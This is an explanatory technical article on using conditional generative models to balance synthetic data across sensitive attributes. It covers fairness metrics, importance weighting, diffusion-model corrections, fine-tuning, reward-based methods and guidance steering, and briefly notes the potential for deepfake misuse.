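# Using generative models to balance synthetic data across sensitive attributes, and the risks of misuse

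## What does it mean to balance generated data across groups?

A generative model trains on many examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as faces of people who do not exist, chest X-rays, or rows in a table of loan applicants. This output, called synthetic data, tends to have the same make-up as the training data. If four in five training records describe men, roughly four in five generated records will too. Balancing means choosing what share of the generated data each group should have and getting the model to produce those shares. The chosen shares are called the target distribution. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age, race or skin tone that could be a basis for unfair treatment.

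### What a generator learns

The usual tool is a conditional generative model (a generator, for short), which produces samples to fit a condition such as a label, a group or a text prompt. Write $x$ for a sample, $y$ for its label (disease or no disease, say) and $s$ for the group. The generator learns $p(x \mid y, s)$, the distribution of samples among cases with that label in that group. The whole dataset is a mixture of these pieces:

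$$p(x) = \sum_{y,s} p(x \mid y, s)\, p(y, s)$$

The first factor describes, for instance, what the X-rays of women with the disease look like. The second is only how common such women are in the data. Once a generator has learned the first factor, the second is a short list of numbers, and whoever draws the samples can swap in another list, $q(y, s)$, without touching the network. (The ratio of $q$ to $p$ is the importance weight, which matters when the generator itself has to learn from skewed data.)

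*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) uses the same decomposition for nearly the opposite purpose. Its table generator, CTGAN, trains on rare categories more often than they occur in the data so that it learns them properly, then restores the original frequencies when it produces the final table. Balancing uses the same training step but produces the final table with balanced frequencies instead of the original ones.

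Several kinds of generator can do this. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample came from the real data. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) fed the label to both networks. They could then choose which handwritten digit to generate, which an unconditioned GAN doesn't allow.

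A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise, so sampling starts from pure noise and ends in a picture (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). *Generative Models* (2026) derives that the condition steers the denoising but does not change the noising step. Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from text prompts, is a diffusion model.

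Tables are harder in one respect, because a row mixes numbers with categories. Table generators include adapted GANs and diffusion models, as well as variational autoencoders, which compress each row into a short code and learn to decode new codes into new rows. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) also describes language models that write rows out as text. Real tables are often heavily skewed. In eight real datasets, Xu and colleagues found that 636 of 1,048 categorical columns had one category in more than 90% of the rows. If a GAN never produces the rare category, the overall distribution changes so little that the discriminator can hardly detect the omission. According to *CTTVAE* (2026), few table generators can yet produce samples on request when the imbalance is severe, and TabDDPM, a well-known diffusion model for tables, does not accept conditions by design.

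Asking a generator for equal numbers of images from each group does not guarantee getting them. *Attribute-Centric Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Cong, Min and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prompt "he is wearing earrings". In the paper's training set of celebrity photographs, earrings appear mostly on women, and generators trained on such data tend to produce a picture of a woman. Anyone who balances data this way therefore has to check the generated images.

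### Two reasons to balance

Some people balance generated data to train another model on it. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, did this for tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They trained a diffusion model on medical images, conditioning it on the diagnosis and in some versions also on a property such as the patient's sensitive attribute. They then sampled that attribute uniformly while preserving the original distribution of diagnoses, mixed the synthetic images with the real ones, and trained a diagnostic classifier on the mixture. Adding synthetic examples to real data is called augmentation, and the classifier trained on the mixture is called the downstream classifier. The synthetic images matter only through their effect on that classifier. Ktena and colleagues distinguish augmenting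 real data from replacing it, and do not claim that replacement works.

Others balance generated data because people use the output directly, as when someone prompts an image generator for "a photo of an engineer" and puts the pictures in a slide deck or an advertisement. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these systems, including user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world. It also cites an audit by Seshadri and colleagues in which the generator exaggerated the skew in its training data: the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training examples.

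In this second use there is no downstream classifier to test, and researchers score the generator by how far the groups' shares in its output are from the target shares. For example, *Debias Anything* (2026) gives Stable Diffusion prompts that name an occupation but no gender, age or race, and its target gives every category of each attribute an equal share. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) likewise defines a fair generator as one that represents the groups equally. A generator can meet that standard and still make poor training data, for example if all its pictures of one group look alike.

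### Measuring fairness

Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 records. Group A has 400 positive records (people with the disease) and 400 negative ones, and group B has 40 positive and 160 negative. Each of these four combinations of group and label is called a group-label cell. Suppose also that a classifier correctly identifies 360 of A's 400 positives and 24 of B's 40, and raises false alarms for 40 people in A and 16 in B. It classifies 888 of the 1,000 records correctly.

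Demographic parity requires that the classifier's decision be independent of the group, so that it flags the same share of each:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = A) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = B)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the decision and $S$ is the group. The example classifier flags 400 of 800 people in A (50%) and 40 of 200 in B (20%), so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. A perfect classifier would miss it by the same amount, because those are the true rates of disease. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises this objection and also points out that parity allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain little about the second group.

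Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people whose true label is positive. The Equal Opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates (TPR):

$$\Delta_{EO} = \lvert \mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{TPR}_B \rvert$$

The classifier finds 90% of the positives in A and 60% in B, a gap of 30 points. A perfect classifier has no gap. The measure ignores false alarms, which occur at a rate of 10% in both groups in this example. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equalized odds" for the stricter requirement that both the detection rate and the false alarm rate match across groups. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) always evaluates the gap on the real population, whatever mixture the classifier trained on. This is sensible because patients arrive in their real proportions.

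Worst-group performance is the classifier's score on the group where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains models to minimise the loss of the worst-off group directly, because a model with a high average score can still do badly on a small group. Much of this literature counts each group-label cell as a group. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) does this for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women, so blond men are a rare cell. In the hospital example, accuracy is 90% in three cells and 60% among B's positives, so the worst-group accuracy is 60% while the overall accuracy is 88.8%. The Equal Opportunity gap can close without any improvement in worst-group accuracy. If the classifier missed another 120 of A's positives, the gap would close entirely, but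 nobody in B would benefit and worst-group accuracy would stay at 60%.

For image generators, Smith and colleagues use demographic parity to mean that each group has an equal share of the output, whatever the real-world statistics are. They contrast it with proportional representation, which matches the output to an outside baseline such as a census or labour statistics. Equal opportunity has no direct counterpart for image generators because a generated picture of an engineer has no true label.

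### Three datasets that all count as balanced

Someone who wants to balance the 1,000 records by adding synthetic ones could mean any of three things.

| Version of the data | A positive | A negative | B positive | B negative | Synthetic records added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| Equal group sizes, unchanged prevalence | 400 | 400 | 160 | 640 | 600 |
| Equal prevalence | 400 | 400 | 160 | 160 | 120 |
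| Equal cells | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

Equalizing the group sizes without changing prevalence requires adding 120 positive and 480 negative records to group B. Both groups then have 800 records, but half of A's are still positive, compared with a fifth of B's. Membership in B is therefore still evidence that a person is healthy, and a classifier that can infer the group from other features can still use it. The positive share of the whole dataset also drops from 44% to 35%.

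Adding 120 positive records to group B is enough to equalize prevalence. Half of each group is then positive, so group and label are no longer statistically linked, but B still makes up only 320 of the 1,120 records.

Equalising the cells means adding 360 positive and 240 negative records to B, so that every cell matches the size of the largest. Ma and colleagues call this full balancing and treat it as removing two separate problems, unequal prevalence and unequal group size, each of which can shift a classifier's decision boundary. Full balancing is also the version that relies most heavily on the generator. Nine in ten of B's positive records are now synthetic, and all 360 derive from what the model could learn from the records of 40 people and any earlier training data.

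The first and third versions both add 600 records, all to group B, and end with 800 records in each group. The two versions would produce different classifiers, but a developer who reports only that the training data are "50/50 by group" has not disclosed which one they built.

Whether prevalence should change at all depends on where B's 20% came from. Ktena and colleagues point out that disease rates can really differ between groups, but that a dataset can also misstate the rates in the population, for instance when some people have worse access to healthcare. If the difference is real, equal prevalence misrepresents the population, though perhaps usefully. Equalizing may correct the data if the dataset misstated the rates. Balancing has a drawback in either case, because a classifier trained on the original, unbalanced distribution may still be more accurate on the real population, as Ma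 and colleagues note.

### Other ways to reach the same numbers

None of these targets requires a generative model. The hospital could equalise the cells by copying each of B's positive records nine times. Reweighting, which makes some examples count more in training without adding any, has much the same effect. Ma and colleagues show that, for an entire population rather than a finite sample, adding perfect synthetic records and reweighting the cells lead to the same learning objective. Synthetic data can therefore have an advantage only when the sample is finite and a generator fills in combinations of features that the 40 records happen to lack, or when a generator pretrained elsewhere brings in outside knowledge. Copies do neither, and a flexible network can memorise them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports a sign of memorisation in standard training, where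 accuracy is high on the worst group's training examples but low on its test examples.

Discarding records takes even fewer resources but wastes more data. Cutting every cell down to the size of the smallest leaves 160 of the 1,000 records. Even so, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) finds that balancing existing data performs competitively with specialised methods. Synthetic samples should have to outperform that baseline to justify the effort of generating them.

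SMOTE, an older technique, is partway between copying records and generating them. It takes a real record $p$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $q$, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them, $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a patient aged 50 ($p$) and a neighbour aged 60 ($q$) yield a new patient aged 57. Cormode and colleagues warn that when several people in the data are similar, the new records are near-duplicates and so may give no useful privacy protection.

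Collecting more real data is the best answer where possible, because new patients can differ from the 40 on file in ways that a model of those 40 would not generate. But it is often not possible. Ktena and colleagues list rare diseases and patient privacy among the obstacles, and *DATGAN* (Lederrey, Hillel and Bierlaire, 2022), a paper on synthetic populations for transport models, describes socio-economic data as prohibitively expensive to gather in some places. Scarce data also hurts the generator. Cormode and colleagues caution that with only a handful of cases of a rare disease, changing any detail risks disguising an important pattern, and synthetic data may be the wrong tool.

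### The same control in other hands

Anyone can use a generator that accepts sex, age and skin tone as conditions. The technique for specifying who appears in 360 synthetic patient records is the same as for specifying who appears in a fabricated photograph of a crime. *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022) presents a method for steering pretrained image generators as a way to remove their biases, but warns that better control also makes it easier to produce targeted images, including deepfakes, which falsely appear to show a real person, place or event. *RichControl* (2025) gives the same warning about a newer method that offers finer control over a pretrained model without further training, so a forger needs less skill and computing power.

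## How can a generator learn balanced output from skewed data?

Users can choose each group's share of the synthetic data only if the generator accepts the group as an input, and training such a generator normally requires group labels. Many large image collections have no such labels, so a generator trained on one of them has no setting for correcting a skew. One remedy is to change the training so that the generator produces the target shares by default.

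In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) developed the approach that later methods extend or use as a baseline. They assume that a developer has a large biased dataset and a much smaller reference dataset with the right make-up. The reference data might come from an organisation such as the World Bank, which carefully collects representative samples but can't do so at internet scale. Neither dataset has group labels, so the developer knows only which dataset each image came from.

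Training a generator on the reference data alone should produce each group in the right proportion, but there are too few images to learn from. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the generator produced no recognisable faces. Pooling the reference data with the biased data gives good images but skewed proportions. Their method also pools the two datasets, but changes how much each image from the biased dataset counts in training.

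### Deriving the weights

Training minimises an average loss $\ell(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The developer wants the average over the reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ but has mostly samples from the biased distribution $p_{\text{bias}}$. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{bias}}$ turns one average into the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(x,\theta)] = \int p_{\text{bias}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)}\,\ell(x,\theta)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{bias}}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,\theta)]$$

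The ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{bias}}(x)$ is the importance weight. The identity holds only if everything in the reference distribution can also occur in the biased one. If the large dataset contained no men, for example, reweighting could not add them.

Nobody can compute either density for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Suppose it sees equal numbers of images from the two datasets and learns $c(x)$, the probability that image $x$ came from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier would output

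$$c(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{bias}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

(If the datasets differ in size, the right-hand side must also be multiplied by the number of biased examples divided by the number of reference examples.) The classifier gets no labels for sex or race. But if women make up 90% of the biased dataset and 50% of the reference set, a male face is evidence that the image came from the reference set, and the classifier can learn this.

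The full algorithm has these steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell reference images from biased images.
2. Compute $w(x) = c(x)/(1-c(x))$ for every image in the biased dataset.
3. Give every reference image a weight of 1, because it already comes from the target distribution.
4. Pool the two datasets and start the generator with random parameters.
5. Draw a random batch $B$ from the pool.
6. Compute the weighted loss, $\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} w(x)\,\ell(x,\theta)$.
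7. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, then return to step 5 until training ends.

The generator can be no better balanced than the weights from steps 1 and 2. The classifier must do more than label most images correctly. Its probabilities go straight into the formula, so about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 must really be reference images. Choi and colleagues checked this on held-out data. They also had to put equal numbers from both datasets into every batch, because otherwise the classifier assigned everything to the larger one. OpenAI later used similar classifier-based weights on the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, to offset a skew that its content filter had introduced.

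### What large weights cost

Suppose a biased dataset has 1,000 records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a reference set is half A and half B. If the two datasets differ only in their group shares, the correct weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a record from A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a record from B. Each group's weights then add up to 500, so the two groups count equally in training.

Equal influence makes the training noisier. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an average about as stable as the weighted one:

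$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

The 1,000 records are now worth about 360. At 80:20 they would be worth 640, and at 99:1 only 40.

The noise arises because a generator learns from small batches. A batch of 64 contains six or seven B records on average, but four or nine is not unusual. With four, B makes up about 38% of the batch's total weight, and with nine about 60%, so successive updates pull the generator toward one group and then the other. A single blurred photograph from B also has nine times the influence of one from A. Choi and colleagues warn of this variance and suggest normalising the weights within each batch, although they didn't see the problem in their own experiments.

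A developer can limit the weights, but this leaves some of the skew in place. Choi and colleagues tried raising the weights to a power. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.75 and 2.2 and the effective sample size rises to 800, but B gets a quarter of the total weight instead of half. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), which deals with misleading correlations rather than demographic groups, caps its estimated weights at 1.9. The same cap here would give an effective sample size of about 745, with B getting 28% of the total weight.

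Weighting also adds no information about B, which still has only 100 records. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the groups in the output more balanced but reduces variation in other features, because the additional faces from the rare group all derive from a small set of originals.

### The CelebA experiments

Choi and colleagues tested the method on about 135,000 faces from CelebA. They used the dataset's attribute labels to build the biased and reference sets and to score the results, but hid them from the algorithm. The biased set was 90% women in one version and 80% in another, and the reference set was half women in both. In a harder version involving both sex and black hair, black-haired women made up 6.3% of the biased set and black-haired men 8.5%. The reference set ranged from a tenth the size of the biased set to the same size.

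Their measure, the fairness discrepancy, is the distance between the group shares in the reference distribution and those in the output. An attribute classifier $p(u \mid x)$ estimates the sensitive attribute $u$ of each image:

$$f = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[p(u \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[p(u \mid x)] \,\right\rVert_2$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator's output distribution. If the target is an even split, a 90:10 output scores 0.57 and a 52:48 output scores 0.03. The attribute classifier was 98% accurate on sex but only about 88% accurate on the four combinations of sex and hair. Choi and colleagues caution that such classifiers can have blind spots on generated images.

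| Biased dataset | Reduction in discrepancy compared with equal weighting | Reduction compared with conditioning on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Skewed by sex and hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

These figures are averages across reference set sizes. Of 100 faces sampled from the reweighted generator in the 90% version, the attribute classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men. Image quality fell slightly.

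The right-hand column covers a simpler method, in which Choi and colleagues trained a generator with the dataset's identity as its condition and then sampled from it with the condition set to "reference". This should work in principle, because the reference images have the right shares. They suspect that the condition was too weak a signal, because it is a single bit that marks which dataset an image came from, and the network has to infer that the datasets differ in the share of men. Conditioning evidently still removed some of the bias, since reweighting beat conditioning by much less than it beat equal weighting. With two attributes, reweighting and conditioning were nearly tied.

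In a further test, they trained a classifier to predict CelebA's "attractive" label, using 165,000 real faces from the biased data and 135,000 generated ones. Without the generated faces, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.038. Adding faces from an equally weighted generator reduced it to 0.032, and adding faces from the reweighted generator reduced it to 0.002, so most of the reduction came from the weights rather than the additional data. Accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable under parity if annotators labelled one sex attractive more often.

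### Adapting the weights to diffusion models

Choi and colleagues used GANs. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) applied the same weights to a diffusion model and found that most of the biased data then had almost no effect on training. In one experiment, women made up 80% of the faces in the biased dataset, and the reference set was an eighth of its size. The correct weights for a half-and-half target would be about 0.6 for women and 2.5 for men, but the classifier gave more than 75% of the biased images a weight below 0.01. It had few reference images and many pixels to compare, so it became far too confident about which dataset each image came from.

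Kim and colleagues' solution uses the noise that diffusion training already adds to images. Noise blurs the differences between the two datasets, which makes the ratio easier to estimate. They therefore train the classifier on images at every noise level $t$ and get a weight $w^t$ for each level. In a two-dimensional example with known densities, this cut the estimation error to 39% of the error with a single fixed weight.

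They also use the ratio a second time. A diffusion model learns the score, the direction in which a small change to a noisy image makes it more probable. The scores under the two distributions differ by a term that the classifier supplies:

$$\nabla \log p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t) = \nabla \log p^t_{\text{bias}}(x_t) + \nabla \log w^t(x_t)$$

Adding this correction to the training target steers the network away from the over-represented group at each denoising step. Kim and colleagues prove that, with exact ratios, their objective has the same optimum as training on unbiased data. They tested the method on a skewed set of object photographs with a 5% reference set, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are, statistically, from real ones, so lower is better. Most of the benefit came from the correction. Weights alone slightly worsened FID from 12.99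 to 13.27, while the correction alone improved it to 11.62 and both together to 11.51.

They also tested the method on the skew that CelebA has naturally, with a 5% reference set and a target of 25% for each combination of sex and hair:

| Training | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
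| One fixed weight per image | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Weights and correction by noise level | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Reference data only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |

The new method moved the shares most of the way to the target. The scores in the FID column depend on group shares as well as image quality. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* compared real photographs of similar quality and found an FID of 1.76 between two sets of white faces, but 12 to 60 between sets of faces from different ethnic groups. A lower FID against a balanced set can therefore mean better pictures, better balance or both.

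### Fine-tuning on the group shares

Most developers can't train a large text-to-image model from scratch, so later methods adjust an existing one. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a loss function that measures how far the output is from a target distribution. The model generates a batch of images for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer, a person", and an attribute classifier estimates the group of each face. The algorithm then finds which images to shift to another group so that the batch matches the target with the least total change. If eight of ten faces look male and the target is half and half, it will tend to pick the three or so that look least clearly male. The loss pushes those toward the other group, while other penalties keep the faces realistic and the images close to the original model's output.

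Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference between the shares of any two groups, so a sex score of 0.67 means a split of about 83:17. Training for sex and race together reduced the sex score from 0.67 to 0.16 and the race score, over four broad categories, from 0.42 to 0.09. Even a perfectly balanced generator would get a sex score of about 0.10 by chance on the 60 images per prompt used for this measure, which means little of the skew remained.

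Correcting one attribute did not correct the others. Training for sex alone left the race score at 0.44, and training for race alone left the sex score at 0.74. Training for sex and race together lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. When Shen and colleagues added an age target of 25% old and 75% young, the older share was 24.8%, and sex and race stayed as balanced as before. The effect was weaker on freely worded prompts from a public dataset, where the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

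One weakness of the method is that a model can lower the loss by fooling the attribute classifier. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net, the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise, some faces that the classifier labeled as one sex looked like the other to a person. They recommend adjusting the part that processes the prompt instead. Training just five artificial words to put in front of every prompt reduced the sex score to 0.24.

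### Retraining a model on its own output

*Fair GANs through model rebalancing* describes a method for developers who have neither the original training data nor a reference set. It needs only an existing GAN and an attribute classifier. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and similar lists tend to give similar faces. The algorithm draws random lists until the classifier places a face in the target group. It then makes small changes to that list, moving steadily further from the starting point, and keeps the results that stay in the group. This produced a balanced set of 13.5 million synthetic faces, which were used to train a new GAN from scratch.

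For race, the fairness discrepancy fell from 0.45 to 0.10, and to 0.09 with an additional loss that penalises any group whose share is too small. That loss barely reduced the discrepancy (from 0.4525 to 0.4503) when applied to the original GAN without the balanced data, possibly because it counts each face as entirely in one group. A small change to a face usually leaves the count the same, so the loss gives the generator little indication of how to improve. Shen and colleagues' loss uses the classifier's probabilities, which respond to small changes.

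The generated images became less varied. Recall, the share of the variation in real images that the generator can reproduce, fell from 0.43 to 0.10. That drop overstates the loss of variety, because the real images used for comparison were themselves racially skewed. On object photographs, where a balanced comparison set existed, recall fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, though a GAN trained on balanced real data reached 0.57. Repeated training on generated data can make a model lose rare cases altogether, so the paper stops after one round.

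The same paper tested a version of Choi and colleagues' weights, based on the classifier's group labels instead of a reference set, and the discrepancy didn't improve (0.46). Choi and colleagues also added balanced real images to the training pool, which may matter. With a reference set as large as the biased one, this addition alone changes a 90:10 skew to 70:30. The later test used only the weights, on a dataset that was 69% white and about 4% Black.

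### Rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning offers another way to fine-tune: the model generates images, a scoring function rates them, and training makes highly rated images more likely. Balance is awkward to reward, because it belongs to a set of images and no single picture can be balanced. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore score sets. For each group, their method takes the best example in a set of $k$ images, and then it adds up these best scores. If every image clearly belongs to one of $D$ groups and group $d$ appears with probability $q_d$, the expected reward is

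$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

which is the expected number of groups that appear at least once. With two groups and $k = 2$, a 90:10 generator earns 1.18 on average and a 50:50 generator 1.5. Equal shares maximise the sum whenever $k$ is greater than 1. With $k = 1$ every generator earns exactly 1, so there is nothing to learn from.

On 200 occupation prompts, training with this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's fairness score across five perceived races from 0.49 to 0.77, where 1 means equal shares. A rival reward that counts group labels reached 0.56. Both results were measured with FairFace, a classifier not used in training. Automatic measures of image quality didn't fall, but no people judged the images.

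The scores pool all the prompts, so they don't show how uneven the output for a single prompt can still be. All five races appeared in a batch of 16 images for only 19% of prompts, up from 9%. A generator equally likely to produce each race would reach 86%. Results also depend on the training prompts. On another model, FLUX.1-dev, training on neutral descriptions of people did not improve the balance of men and women in occupations, because images for the two kinds of prompt were skewed toward opposite sexes. The method can only reward what the model already produces, so it can't introduce a group that never appears.

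Human preferences can also guide the training, though they need not be preferences about balance. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Physicians saw a description such as "Age above 75, Demented" with two images, and chose the one that better showed the disease. The researchers then trained the model on these choices using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred kind of image more likely. This teaches the model to show signs of dementia in an old brain, such as widened grooves in its surface, but does not directly affect how many old brains it generates.

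FairGen gets its balance from resampling, which shows the model rare group-label cells more often. One version weights each example by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in its cell, and a gentler version uses $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a cell of 40 and a cell of 400, the rare examples count ten times as much under the first rule and about three times as much under the second. Both rules add weight to cells that are proving harder to learn, and a further loss term compares the model's predictions for the same noisy image under different conditions. Li and colleagues then generate extra images for the under-represented cells, and report fairer diagnosis by the downstream classifiers. (Other fine-tuning methods aim for equal image quality across groups instead of equal numbers.)

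### What each method requires

| Method | Group labels on the training data | Reference data | Attribute classifier in training | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Shen and colleagues | No | No, but real faces for realism | Yes | Access to its parameters |
| *Fair GANs through model rebalancing* | No | No | Yes | Control of its random input |
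| Onoda and colleagues | No | No | Yes, or another source of group scores | Access to its parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, with diagnoses | No, but physicians' choices | No | Access to its parameters |

A method that doesn't use labels may still depend on them indirectly. An attribute classifier learns its categories from labelled faces, and a reference set is useful only if someone has confirmed that its composition is right. A hospital that already records sex and diagnosis can resample by each combination of the two without estimating any ratios. A developer with unlabelled images can use a trustworthy reference set to avoid having a classifier define the groups during training, but weights estimated from a very small reference set can be badly wrong.

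None of this helps someone who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* that many of the most capable models are available mainly this way, so their users have to work with the prompts and the finished outputs.

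## How can the output be balanced without retraining the generator?

Someone who can't retrain a generator can still change its inputs, intervene while it runs, or choose which outputs to keep. Intervening while it runs requires a copy of the model.

### Drawing equal numbers

If the generator accepts the group as an input, the operator only has to choose how many samples of each group and label to request. In *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) keep the same label frequencies as the real data and sample the sensitive attributes uniformly, as Ktena and colleagues did with medical images. For the 1,000 hospital records described earlier, this would produce two equal groups, each with a disease prevalence of 44%.

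The operator can also stop partway to full balance. Yang and colleagues move each group's share from its original value toward the average in ten equal steps, so an 80:20 split becomes 65:35 at step five. They scored each step with equal weight on accuracy and fairness. Full balance, at step ten, scored best on two of their three datasets and step nine scored best on the third, though other weights could favour other steps.

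Overwriting the sensitive attributes in an existing table is no substitute. Yang and colleagues found that doing so did not remove the bias from classifiers trained on the table, and could make them less accurate. If a program changes "male" to "female" in a row, the job, hours and income in that row still follow the pattern for men.

### Steering the generation process

Most diffusion models follow their condition through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step $t$, the network estimates the noise in the current sample $x_t$ twice, once with the condition $c$ and once without it. The sampler then combines the two estimates:

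$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, c) = \epsilon(x_t) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

With a guidance weight $w$ of 0, the condition has no effect, and with a weight of 1, the sampler uses the conditional estimate unchanged. Larger weights exaggerate the features that distinguish samples that fit the condition. To apply several conditions, the sampler adds a bracketed term for each, with its own weight. An operator can therefore combine "firefighter" with "woman" for one image and with "man" for the next.

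Guidance can also worsen a skew. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) gives the target distribution of guidance as proportional to $q(x)\,q(y \mid x)^w$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, but rates "firefighter" as twice as likely for a picture of a man as for a picture of a woman. With $w = 1$, two thirds of its firefighters would be men. With $w = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the ratio would be $2^{7.5}$, or about 181 men to each woman. Real samplers only approximate the formula, but when Sakurai and Sato generated nine portraits of a firefighter with Stable Diffusion 3.5, all nine showed white men.

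Before diffusion models became standard, steering meant changing the random numbers that a GAN turns into a picture. In 2020, Tan, Shen and Zhou found directions in the space of these numbers along which a chosen attribute of the face changes. Without changing the GAN, they shifted a set of points along these directions to balance the resulting faces, fitted a simple distribution to the shifted points, and drew new points from it.

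Yang and colleagues adapted guidance to tables, using a diffusion model that they had trained on labels and groups. Their sampler pushes each row toward its label and, after a warm-up period, toward each of its sensitive attributes. A gate switches off the push toward the group wherever the estimates for the label and the group differ by more than a threshold, so that changing the group doesn't undo the features that go with the label.

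The method was tested on public datasets about income, bank marketing and reoffending by training a classifier on the synthetic rows and running it on real ones. On average, the classifier selected the less favoured group at 68% of the other group's rate, compared with 46% after training on real data. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Most of that loss probably comes from using synthetic data at all, because TabSyn, a leading table generator that does no balancing, reached only 0.86. But the balanced tables were much less faithful to the real data than TabSyn's. The average error in the distribution of a single column was 11.9%, against 1.5% for TabSyn, and only part of this reflects the deliberate change in group shares.

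For text-to-image models, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, steer the text embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts a prompt. The network's parameters don't change. To balance men and women, the method works as follows:

1. Make a rough preview from each random starting point.
2. Use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to rank the previews from most male to most female.
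3. Assign the target "male" to the first half of the ranking and "female" to the second half, so that few pictures have to change much.
4. Begin the full generation, with a small correction to the embedding near the start.
5. From 10% to 50% of the way through, repeatedly estimate what the finished picture will look like and score the estimate with CLIP against both the target group and the original prompt.
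6. After each estimate, adjust the embedding to improve both scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

The method has to act early because later changes affect only details. But when each part was tested separately, one early correction lowered the imbalance score only from 0.82 for the unmodified model to 0.81 (0 means equal shares). Repeated corrections alone lowered it to 0.29, and using both lowered it to 0.25.

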